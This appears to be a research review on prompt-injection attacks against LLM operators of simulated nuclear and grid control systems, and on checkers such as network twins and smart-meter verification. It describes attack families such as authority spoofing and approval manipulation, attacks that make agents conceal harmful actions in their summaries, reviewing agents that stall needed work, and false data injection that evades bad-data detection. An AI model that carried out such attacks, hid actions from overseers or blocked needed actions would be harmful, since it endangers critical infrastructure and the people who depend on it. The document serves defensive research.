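Many security tests use another language model to judge from the target's output whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with human ratings of 6,642 responses to harmful requests. The judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and some attacks looked much more successful than they were because judges classed harmless answers as harmful. The sample was hard to judge because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already classed as harmful.

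What a model writes when acting as an operator may not match what it does. It may write a cautious explanation and open the valve anyway, or agree with the attacker and then do nothing. The state of the simulated plant shows whether the attack worked, so no judge is needed to assess the text.

But this measure misses harm that doesn't cause the loss of a safety function. The benchmark includes attempts to extract the operators' confidential instructions, and its designers take the low success rates, 9.0% and 10.6% for two models, as a sign that the instructions are well protected. Those rates count only lost safety functions, so a model could have revealed all its instructions without raising its rate.

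A lost function doesn't prove that the attack caused it, either. Many sessions begin with a small coolant leak, which a team could mishandle without an attacker's help. The researchers separate unprovoked failures from attack successes in principle, but they publish no results for runs without an attacker. The failure rate in such runs could be substantial. In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-4o shut down and restart a simulated reactor with no attacker present. Over 100 trials, a team of three agents had a completion rate of 78%, and a single agent had a rate of 66%.

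### The same attacks on four models

To compare models on equal terms, the researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions word for word against four of them.

| Model | Sessions ending in a lost safety function | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1 |

Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The researchers conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, and call this their principal finding. But chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed at its own rate, independently of the others, the expected number of sessions defeating at least one would be

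$$149 \times \left[1 - \left(1-\tfrac{13}{149}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{17}{149}\right)^2\left(1-\tfrac{18}{149}\right)\right] \approx 55$$

and the expected number defeating all four would be 0.02. The published totals also reveal how many sessions defeated two or three models.

| Models defeated | Actual sessions | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
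| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 1 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

If anything, the models shared slightly more failures than independent models would have.

Each model also went through the sessions only once, with a single random seed. The same model might lose a different set of sessions on a second run. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found this kind of instability in a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. Many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. So the replay can't show whether four different models protect a plant any better than four runs of one model would.

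### Attacks that adapt to the model

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also tested on a larger scale, across eight combinations of starting condition, safeguards and adviser, with 72 sessions per model for each combination. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Both rates are far higher than in the replay, where GPT-5.4 mini had the higher rate of the two.

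In the larger test, an attacking model wrote new messages for each target and adjusted them after every turn, whereas the replay used the same messages however the operators responded, so a follow-up might no longer fit the conversation. The researchers had also filtered the recorded sessions, for example by removing those with ambiguous results. The filtering left out one of the eight combinations, where GPT-5.4 mini had done exceptionally well, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because across the other seven, GPT-5.4 mini still averaged 27% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 37%.

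Claude led by only four sessions in the replay, which could easily be luck. The gap in the larger test, with 574 valid sessions per model, is much harder to attribute to chance. A utility that chose between the two models on the replay alone would pick Claude, which did worse against an attacker who adapts.

The table gives the success rates of the four attack families, in per cent.

| Attack family | GPT, adaptive | Claude, adaptive | GPT, replay | Claude, replay | Gemma, replay | Qwen, replay |
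|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8 | 54.2 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2 | 50.3 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Urgency injection | 18.9 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Knowledge-driven extraction | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Authority spoofing was the most effective attack family against both models in the adaptive test. That fits the earlier result on network agents, where false claims of approval worked better than crude instructions. The replay columns are less reliable because each family had only 29 to 48 sessions. Qwen's 6.5% for authority spoofing, for example, is two sessions out of 31.

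All four models are small, although the researchers call them frontier models. Larger models may resist attacks better. In the competition, attacks succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% against the larger Claude Opus 4.5. But Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026) reports that in newer tests, South Korea's AI Safety Institute found no model that fully blocked outside attacks on agents. Attacks that planted false information in the agents' long-term memory succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across seven models.

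### Safeguards that helped one model and not the other

*NRT-Bench* has ten optional safeguards. They include checks on the sender's signature, a two-person rule for important actions, a requirement to cite a procedure, and a limit on how many messages one sender can submit. The researchers ran the adaptive test with all ten on and with all ten off. The table gives the percentage of sessions that ended in a lost safety function.

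| Starting condition | GPT: safeguards off | GPT: on | Claude: off | Claude: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with adviser | 18.1 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Normal operation, no adviser | 26.4 | 20.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak, with adviser | 40.3 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak, no adviser | 23.6 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| All | 27.1 | 20.2 | 36.4 | 38.5 |

The safeguards lowered GPT-5.4 mini's overall rate by 7 percentage points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2. With fewer than 300 sessions in each group, a 2-point rise is well within chance, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards harmed Claude. But Claude showed no sign of the benefit that a utility would have expected after testing the same safeguards on GPT. More than half of GPT's improvement came from one row of the table, and that result also needs repeating.

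The researchers suggest that the safeguards react to structured messages, such as a formal request for an action, and that Claude wrote more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose.

The safety adviser's effect was also inconsistent. With the safeguards on and the plant running normally, adding the adviser cut GPT's losses from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the session logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT-based adviser rejected. With a coolant leak and no safeguards, adding the adviser raised GPT's losses from 23.6% to 40.3%. Averaged over all conditions, however, it lowered losses by about 3 percentage points for both models.

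A hard-coded lock is more predictable. In *NRT-Bench*, ordinary software rejects any attempt to silence certain critical alarms, whatever the attacker writes. The researchers credit the lock with keeping one type of attack, masking a pressure alarm, to 8% success against GPT and 14% against Claude. However, they didn't test the lock separately, and attacks that aimed to suppress the locked alarms still ended in a lost safety function in 17% of sessions with GPT and 42% with Claude. Presumably the alarms stayed on and the operators lost control of the plant in some other way, since the lock blocks only certain actions and an attacker can try others.

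### Teams that share a blind spot

When one model plays all five roles, their opinions are not independent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which every agent used the same model, with no attacker. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task forced a choice between catching nearly all cases and keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.

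Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the work and often ignored or explained away dangers elsewhere. Having them review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. *NRT-Bench* has settings in which the adviser can veto actions, but the eight combinations included only an adviser without that power or no adviser.

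Human advisers can also lose their independence. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes studies of nuclear plant crews at a research laboratory in Norway. The crew's technical adviser was supposed to stay independent but became part of the team and took on tasks from the supervisor. Advisers seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

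### Requiring different models to agree

*NRT-Bench* proposes a panel of different models that would allow an action only if every member approved it. The paper calculates that a panel of its four models would have blocked all 50 successful sessions, but describes this as an upper limit.

The calculation assumes that a model which survived a session would have vetoed the action that defeated another model. The experiment didn't test this. Each model ran its own copy of the plant, so the teams may have faced different decisions over a session. A real panel would have to judge the same proposed action on the same plant.

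The recorded attacks also weren't aimed at a panel. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. The attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. An attacker who gets past the strongest member of a panel may therefore get past several others with the same message. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) argues more generally that combined defences help only to the extent that their errors differ, and that an opponent can look for what the defences have in common.

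Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little useful diversity among models from 20 providers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models made the software they wrote more reliable, but by less than half as much as if their errors had been independent. It warns that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models.

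Unanimity has a cost even without an attack. If four models each wrongly reject 5% of necessary actions, independently of one another, the panel rejects

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

of them. In Cha and colleagues' simulated reactor, a single reviewing agent sometimes rejected plans until the work stalled, which accounted for a substantial part of the team's failures. An attacker could exploit this deliberately, because persuading one member to say no is enough to block an action. In an accident, that could be the action that saves the plant.

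A panel therefore makes more sense where waiting is safe. A grid operator can usually postpone a planned maintenance outage while the models disagree. If a line is overloading and a generator must reduce its output within minutes, a panel that can't agree may do as much harm as a bad command.

### Human approval

Because a program stood in for the human approver, *NRT-Bench* gives little evidence of how well a person would catch a bad request. In the adaptive test, attacks that tried to manipulate the approval step led to a lost safety function in 37.5% of GPT's sessions and 49.2% of Claude's. A person might notice a strange request that satisfied the program's rules, but can also get tired, hurry or trust the software too much.

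The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make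 this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate was 9.0% for members of the public and 3.9% for US military cadets.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases where it was wrong. The pathologists and cadets had also formed their own judgement before they saw the advice. For important switching decisions, a utility could likewise ask the operator to choose an action before showing the model's proposal, if there is time.

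The evidence closest to a control room comes from the Halden studies. At a training centre, researchers gave unlicensed operators a computerised procedure that automatically checked whether the plant met the conditions for each step, then made some of the checks give wrong results. The operators noticed when the software wrongly showed a red cross, but not when it wrongly showed a green tick. In a follow-up at a real plant's training simulator, the crew caught the errors because they checked everything, as their rules and training required. Bye notes that such checking can add to the supervisor's workload, and asks what would happen in more complex situations.

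A malicious action that a model recommends as routine resembles the false green tick, and the model may also hide the reason for its recommendation. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of the attack. Of the attacks that made the agent take the harmful action, about half also met the requirements for the message with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about a quarter did with Claude Opus 4.5. An operator who approves actions based on the agent's own summary would have little chance of catching these attacks.

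Software can also check a plan after a person approves it. In a reactor agent that Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) designed in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, software checks each step of the approved plan before the agent carries it out. One check confirms that the equipment is available. The other applies fixed safety rules and then uses a language model to assess the remaining risk. If a step fails a check, the system revises the plan and sends it back to the operator. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the design on three scenarios, none of which involved an attack. The model that assesses risk could be open to the same manipulation as the one that wrote the plan, so the fixed rules matter more for security. On a grid, the approval screen should show the exact command and its effects, calculated by a separate model of the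 network, so that the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

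## Checking each proposed action against a model of the network

Software can calculate what a command would do to the grid without reading the text that led to it. In TwinGridShield, which Rafy published in August 2026, the language model proposes a command, a network twin predicts the result, and the software releases the command to the equipment only if the predicted grid stays within set limits. The 2026 tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* rates the equivalent check as partial in Grid-Agent and implicit in X-GridAgent, a similar system.

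### The release rule

The language model can propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one location, or do nothing. A format check first confirms that the command is complete, names real equipment and has numbers in the permitted range.

The twin then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state. It uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation in which the flow on a line depends only on the line's properties and the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The result is acceptable if the network stays in one piece, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected load is below a set maximum, with a separate maximum for critical loads. In symbols, the software releases command $a$ in state $x$ only if

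$$G(x,a) = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is well formed}] \times \mathbf{1}[\hat{f}(x,a) \in S] = 1$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $\hat{f}(x,a)$ is the state the twin predicts, and $S$ is the set of states within the limits. If $G$ is 0, the equipment receives nothing, and an operator or a separately certified controller gets a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

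Rafy assumes that an attacker can make the language model propose any well-formed command but can't send one to the equipment directly. Clever wording therefore gives the attacker no advantage at this stage. He proves that no released command takes the grid outside the limits, provided that:

1. every command for the equipment goes through the check;
2. the equipment carries out only released commands;
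3. the twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits cover.

Engineers can enforce the first two by giving the language model no credentials for the equipment. The third is never exactly true of a real grid.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a command's purpose, so an injected order to disconnect customers would pass if it kept the disconnected load below the maximum.

### A valid order that would overload a line

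In the earlier substation example, two outgoing lines carry 61 MW and 40 MW, and the second can carry at most 90 MW. Suppose a tampered work order causes the model to open the first line.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The line exists, and "open" is a permitted action | Pass |
| Network twin | The second line would carry 61 + 40 = 101 MW, above its 90 MW rating | Reject |

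Format checks are still useful against other errors. When Mylonas and colleagues turned off the checks in the Greek grid assistant, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution. But no check of a command's form can detect this overload, because the same command would be harmless on a night when the two lines together carried 70 MW.

### The test on a 14-bus network

Rafy compared four ways of handling commands on the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test case with five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The test case has no suitable ratings, so he set each branch's limit at 135% of its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher.

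A program picked commands at random, without using a language model, and Rafy set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time in attacked trials. In 500 such trials, it chose 421 unsafe commands.

| Safeguard | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| Network twin | 0 |

These figures follow largely from the test's design. The 421 reflects the 84% setting and does not measure how easily an attacker can mislead a model. All the commands were well formed, so the format check had to pass them. Of the four simulated kinds of injection, the filter recognised explicit commands and role-play but missed disguised instructions and poisoned procedures, so about half the unsafe commands got through.

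The twin's score of zero was also to be expected, because the same network model, with the same data and limits, determined which commands counted as unsafe. The result confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly.

In the 500 trials without an attack, the program still chose 40 unsafe commands, which represent mistakes a model makes without being attacked. The twin stopped all 40, while the text filter stopped none because there was no malicious text to find.

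The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds. TwinGridShield also logs each decision with a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes to the log are detectable. Each entry records the grid's state, the command, the decision and the reason, but not the text the model had read.

### When the twin's data are wrong

Rafy's second experiment is more informative because the twin's data no longer matched the simulated grid. In one version, the true load at each location was randomly higher or lower than the twin's value. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than the recorded one. The table gives the percentage of unsafe commands that the twin accepted.

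| Maximum load error, or shortfall in every rating | Load errors | Overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94 | 10.24 |
| 10% | 4.02 | 16.85 |
| 20% | 5.63 | 30.09 |

The falsified data-sheet rating of 110 MW described earlier would cause this kind of error at the substation. The twin would correctly predict a flow of 101 MW but still release the command, because that flow is below the falsified rating.

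Random load errors do less damage because they partly cancel out. If a line supplies four loads of 25 MW, each with an independent error of up to 20%, the total is typically wrong by only about 6 MW and is as likely to be lower than expected as higher. The rating errors, by contrast, were each the full 20% and all made the grid weaker than the twin's model of it, so the comparison doesn't prove that ratings matter more than measurements in general. Load errors that were all in the same direction would be more dangerous, and an attacker who falsified the twin's data would choose such errors.

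Overstated ratings also occur without an attacker. Hot, still air cools a line poorly, so the line can safely carry less power. According to FERC's *Docket No. RM20-16*, a US rulemaking on line ratings, ratings fixed for a season or longer are often too cautious but may sometimes overstate what the system can carry.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested other mistakes in a utility's records. The simulated network had 123 nodes and 26 solar installations, and each request was for some of the installations to export more power. Exporting more raises the local voltage, which had to stay within 5% of its nominal value. The twin used AC power flow, the full calculation that includes voltage. With correct records and bad-data detection, it approved 3% of unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage it approved when the records were wrong.

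| Error in the records | Twin alone | With bad-data detection | With detection and a 0.5% safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 43 | 42 | 13 |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Voltage regulator setting reported one step too low | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Inverter's voltage control off but listed as on | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Switch positions out of date | 44 | 0 | 0 |

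Bad-data detection caught the large error in switch positions but barely helped with subtler errors. When the switch error was present, it also made the checker reject every safe request, which would continue until someone corrected the records.

Rafy suggests safety margins as one remedy, and Xia measured how many safe requests they reject. With correct records, a 0.5% margin rejected 51% of safe requests, and a 1% margin rejected all of them. Xia had chosen safe requests within 1% of the limit. A margin would reject far fewer on a grid with spare capacity, but operators need the most help when the grid is near its limits.

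### Voltage, dynamics and the next failure

DC power flow leaves out voltage and the reactive power that supports it. TwinGridShield could therefore approve a command that keeps every line within its rating but lets the voltage fall too low. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) warn in *PowerAgentBench-SS* that the DC model in their benchmark for grid agents is not a replacement for AC security analysis.

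Rafy also left out dynamics, the swings in frequency, power and voltage just after a change. A grid may become unstable during these swings even if its final state would be acceptable. He did not test cascading failures or out-of-date records of which lines are connected.

TwinGridShield's rule also covers only the state right after the command. Grid operators normally require the new state to pass contingency analysis too, under a standard called the N-1 criterion because it allows for the loss of any one component.

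The European grid disturbance of 4 November 2006 did not involve AI, but it shows why the N-1 criterion matters. The German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line earlier than planned, at a shipyard's request. According to a timeline from EPRG (2024), a Cambridge energy research group, E.ON judged the switching safe without an N-1 calculation, and later analysis found that the grid would not have met the criterion. Many lines tripped and the grid split into three areas, according to the final report by ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators.

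Incorrect information played a part too. The protection devices at the two ends of a heavily loaded line had different settings. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of grid operators, calls this information critical and criticises E.ON for giving it no specific attention. EPRG adds that E.ON's dispatchers did not know about the difference. A twin with the wrong settings in its records would also have missed it.

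Adding an N-1 check to TwinGridShield would take little computation on a small network. After a command opens one of the 20 branches, the software would have to simulate the loss of each remaining branch and each generator, which would take about 4 milliseconds at Rafy's speeds. Checking every pair of failures takes much more computation, since the 46 branches in *PowerAgentBench-SS* form 1,035 pairs.

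### Sequences of actions

Rafy tested single commands on a grid that was within its limits before each command. If a line is already overloaded and clearing the overload takes several steps, his rule rejects the first step because the grid would still be outside its limits afterward. An operator would then have to take over in an emergency, when an agent's speed might be most useful.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem with the language model Qwen3-14B on a small simulated network. They ran 24 scenarios five times each, and every scenario needed several actions. A checker that accepted an action only if it left the grid fully repaired blocked recovery in all 120 runs. A checker that accepted any action that didn't raise the total overload by more than 5% allowed recovery in 96.

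The total overload score can fall even when one line gets worse. If two lines have scores of 10 each and an action changes them to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but the first line's score nearly doubles. SiLR simulates each action and accepts it only if the action overloads no new line and makes no existing overload more than marginally worse. With this rule, all 120 runs recovered.

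The rule allows each overload score to rise by 5% at every step because the available actions are coarse. Over the eight steps of a run, a score could in principle grow by a factor of $1.05^8 \approx 1.48$. A limit on the total increase since the start of the run would prevent this buildup.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the language model in 60 runs. They injected instructions, added false statements that all readings were normal, or told the model to make changes too small to help. No attack left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, and none produced a false report of recovery. But they didn't count an attack as successful if it only stopped the model from repairing an overload, even though the overloaded line might then fail on a real grid.

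### Errors in what the agents receive

The false statements in SiLR reached only the language model, while the checker kept an accurate simulator. In two tests on the Greek grid assistant, Mylonas and colleagues corrupted the measurements themselves, using extreme values and non-numeric entries. The corrupted data reached the operator only in summaries marked as implausible or incomplete. A false reading in the normal range would presumably get no such mark, and their control layer doesn't calculate an action's effect on the grid.

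*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) examines errors in the messages that agents pass to one another. On a simulated rural network, one model forecast demand and renewable output, another estimated voltages, and a very small language model controlled batteries and renewable generation. The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped values and old data. Their system compares the messages with measurements and a network model, then corrects suspicious values and unsafe actions.

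Without protection, about 38 faulty actions per run reached the grid, and 0.07% of voltage values were outside their limits. GridAnchor reduced both to zero. An ordinary network twin with the same correction steps also blocked every faulty action and left 0.0002% of voltage values outside their limits. With only 16 test days, that small difference from GridAnchor could easily be chance. GridAnchor missed most old messages that were consistent with each other, which is a concern for any checker that relies on up-to-date data.

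GridAnchor's corrections leave a margin below the voltage limit to allow for prediction errors. A margin based on error-free messages should have been large enough 95% of the time, but in trial runs it was large enough for only 33% of the corrections. The voltage estimate was the main source of error when GridAnchor made corrections, and Bahi and Masrur had to make the margin almost four times larger. A utility should therefore set its margin using data from the disturbed conditions in which the checker has to intervene.

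## False solar telemetry that misleads both an agent and its checker

A network twin needs the grid's present state to predict the effect of a command, and it usually gets that state from the same telemetry as the agent it checks. If an attacker falsifies the telemetry, the agent may propose a harmful action and the twin may approve it, because both calculate from the same wrong voltages. Bahi and Masrur's checker is not designed for this case.

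### How false readings pass the tests

In the simplified DC power flow model, each reading depends linearly on the state of the grid:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown quantities that describe the state, and $e$ is the list of meter errors. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. State estimation finds the best fit,

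$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

where $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The residuals that bad-data detection tests are the differences $z - H\hat{x}$, and it raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can shift the estimate without changing the residuals at all. Suppose the attacker wants to shift it by $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The formula then gives $\hat{x} + c$, and the residuals are

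$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

exactly as before. The false readings are the ones that the same meters would have shown if the grid had really been in the shifted state, so no test of the residuals can tell the two situations apart.

An attacker who controls any set of more than $m - n$ meters can always find such a change. An attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer. In a simulated network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one chosen part of the estimate.

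The attacker still has to know $H$, which changes whenever the utility takes a line out for maintenance, and alter readings from meters that are often inside guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also expected that experienced operators might notice something odd in the results.

The effect a single false reading can have depends on what else measures the same quantity. Suppose a line carries 60 MW, each meter has a typical error of 1 MW, and an attacker changes one meter's reading to 75 MW. The third column gives the sum of the squared residuals, with each residual divided by the typical error of its source before squaring. Ordinary errors alone would push this sum above the alarm threshold 1% of the time.

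| Information about the flow | Best estimate (MW) | Sum of squares | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three meters: 60, 60 and 75 | 65 | 150 | 9.2 |
| Two meters: 60 and 75 | 67.5 | 112.5 | 6.6 |
| One meter: 75, and a forecast of 60 with a typical error of 10 | 74.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| One meter: 75 | 75 | 0 | None |

With three meters, the test raises an alarm, and the altered meter has the largest residual. With two, the test still raises an alarm but can't show which meter is wrong. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) calls this a critical set. With one meter, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual is always zero. Engineers call this a critical measurement, and *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) concludes that the software has to accept it unchecked.

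The row with the forecast is almost as bad. The forecast differs from the meter by 15 MW, but forecasts are often wrong by 10 MW, so the difference looks normal. The estimate moves 99% of the way to the false reading, a share called the reading's leverage. Leverage is one third with three equally good meters, one half with two, and 1 for a critical measurement.

### Why little else contradicts solar telemetry

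Transmission grids have many more measurements than unknowns, but local distribution grids don't, because meters at every point would cost too much. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (Mamudi, Stiasny and Cremer, 2026) used a standard test network with 15 nodes and only 17 real measurements for 28 unknowns. Forecasts and typical load profiles, called pseudo-measurements, replaced the missing measurements.

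Such forecasts are a poor check on anything else, partly because their errors may all go in the same direction. When Mamudi and colleagues made every forecast 30% too low, the true voltage was inside the estimator's 68% confidence range only 30% of the time. The calculated uncertainty did not reflect this bias, because it depends on how much the forecasts are assumed to vary and not on whether their average is right.

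Solar telemetry on a local grid therefore resembles the case of one meter and a rough forecast. In Xia's simulated network, load forecasts were typically off by 30%, while solar units reported their power to within about 1% of their rating. The median leverage of the reported solar power was 0.99, so if an attacker added 100 kW to a typical unit's report, the estimate would rise by about 99 kW, leaving a residual of only 1 kW.

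*Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) recommends extra meters wherever a single reading could have too much influence. But more readings from the same solar manufacturer may not help, because an attacker who controls its servers can make all the false readings agree.

Some evidence suggests that attackers could reach this channel. The security company Forescout (2025) found 46 new vulnerabilities in the products of three large inverter makers. An inverter converts a solar panel's output for the grid and usually also reports that output. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker take over Growatt's inverters through its cloud service. The manufacturers have since fixed all the reported flaws.

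Attackers have already reached equipment that handles such telemetry. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025. The attackers damaged control devices at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. This cut the farms' communication with the distribution operator, though the farms kept generating power. The operator lost data rather than receiving false data, but the attackers had entered the internal networks through which the farms reported.

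### A checker with the same blind spot

Xia tested how false solar telemetry would affect an agent's checker by simulating two versions of the 123-node network used in the tests of faulty records. One version was the true grid, and the other was the operator's model, built from records and measurements. The agent and the checker had access only to the operator's model, while a separate program used the true grid to determine each action's real effect.

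| Source | What it supplies | Typical error | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | Voltage at the substation and regulators, power at four switches | 0.3% for voltage, about 1% for power | No |
| Solar telemetry | Power and voltage of each solar unit | 1% of rating for power, 0.3% for voltage | Yes |
| Forecasts | Load at each location | 30% | No |
| Utility records | Network layout and equipment settings | Varies | No, but they may be wrong |
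| Smart meters | Voltage at customers' and solar units' connections | 0.3% fixed, plus 0.1% per reading | No |

The table lists the channels and records on which the evidence depends. An ordinary checker and the agent's own state estimate both use the first four sources, so false data in those sources can mislead both, and agreement between them is weak confirmation.

The 26 solar units had a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. Each case involved a request around midday to export more power from two to five neighbouring units, which the utility had limited to at most 20% of what they could produce. The voltage limit was again 1.05 times the nominal value. Xia chose the amounts in the 1,654 requests so that the highest voltage would end up between 1.0505 and 1.065 times the nominal value for unsafe requests, and between 1.04 and 1.0495 for safe ones.

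The attacker controlled all the solar telemetry and knew both the operator's model and the other measurements. The false readings made the predicted voltage look acceptable while disturbing the bad-data tests as little as possible. In the typical case, no reported solar voltage changed by more than about 0.5%. The main test statistic rose by 0.9, and a rise of about 30 was needed to set off an alarm.

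A network twin with bad-data detection would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests in this test if the telemetry had been correct, but it approved 95% of them when the telemetry was false. Without bad-data detection, the twin works much like TwinGridShield, and it approved all 147 under the same attack.

Even with bad-data detection, the twin approved 83% of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, so the unsafe approvals were not all marginal cases. The attacker knew the safety margin and aimed just inside it, so the twin still approved 71% of unsafe requests with a 0.5% margin. A 1% margin reduced this to 22% but also rejected every safe request.

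An attacker who controlled only the telemetry of the units making the request succeeded much less often, getting 39% of unsafe requests approved. Correct readings from the other solar units contradicted the false ones there. A utility might therefore reduce the risk by spreading its solar units across more than one company's servers, although Xia didn't test different ways of dividing them.

These results all come from single moments in one simulated network. Half of its solar capacity was behind one voltage regulator, where all the requests near the limit arose. The 95% figure shows how badly this kind of checker can fail against a capable attacker, but another network might have more measurements that contradict the false ones.

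### Checking the result with smart meters

Xia's remedy was to take voltage readings from four smart meters, which the attacker did not control, and use them to recalculate the result of the action. The checker approves the request only if, at every one of these meters,

$$\text{measured voltage} + \text{predicted rise} \leq 1.05$$

Suppose the true voltage at a solar unit's connection is 1.040 and the request would raise it by 0.015, to 1.055. False telemetry has lowered the estimate to 1.033, so the ordinary checker calculates 1.048 and approves the request. A checker that uses a smart meter reading of 1.040 calculates the correct value, 1.055, and rejects the request.

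A simpler check would be to see whether the meter's reading contradicts the estimate. They differ here by 0.007, about twice the meter's typical error. A test that tolerates normal meter errors could easily let this difference pass, even though it decides whether the action is safe. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Check added to the twin with bad-data detection | Unsafe requests approved under attack (%) | Safe requests rejected without an attack (%) |
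|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 3 |
| Read four solar voltages again and compare them with the estimate | 94 | 3 |
| Add the predicted rise to the repeated solar readings | 82 | 18 |
| Compare four smart-meter readings with the estimate | 58 | 4 |
| Add the predicted rise to the smart-meter readings | 3.2 | 21 |
| Do the same, then try out part of the action | 3.1 | 22 |

Rereading the solar voltages hardly helped, because the attacker could repeat the false values. Readings from the smart meters helped much more, but mainly when they replaced the estimated voltage in the calculation.

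In the last row, the checker first allows a quarter or half of the requested increase and measures whether the voltage rises as predicted. This trial step made almost no difference here because the false telemetry mostly distorted the starting voltage rather than the predicted rise. It is more useful when the network model is wrong.

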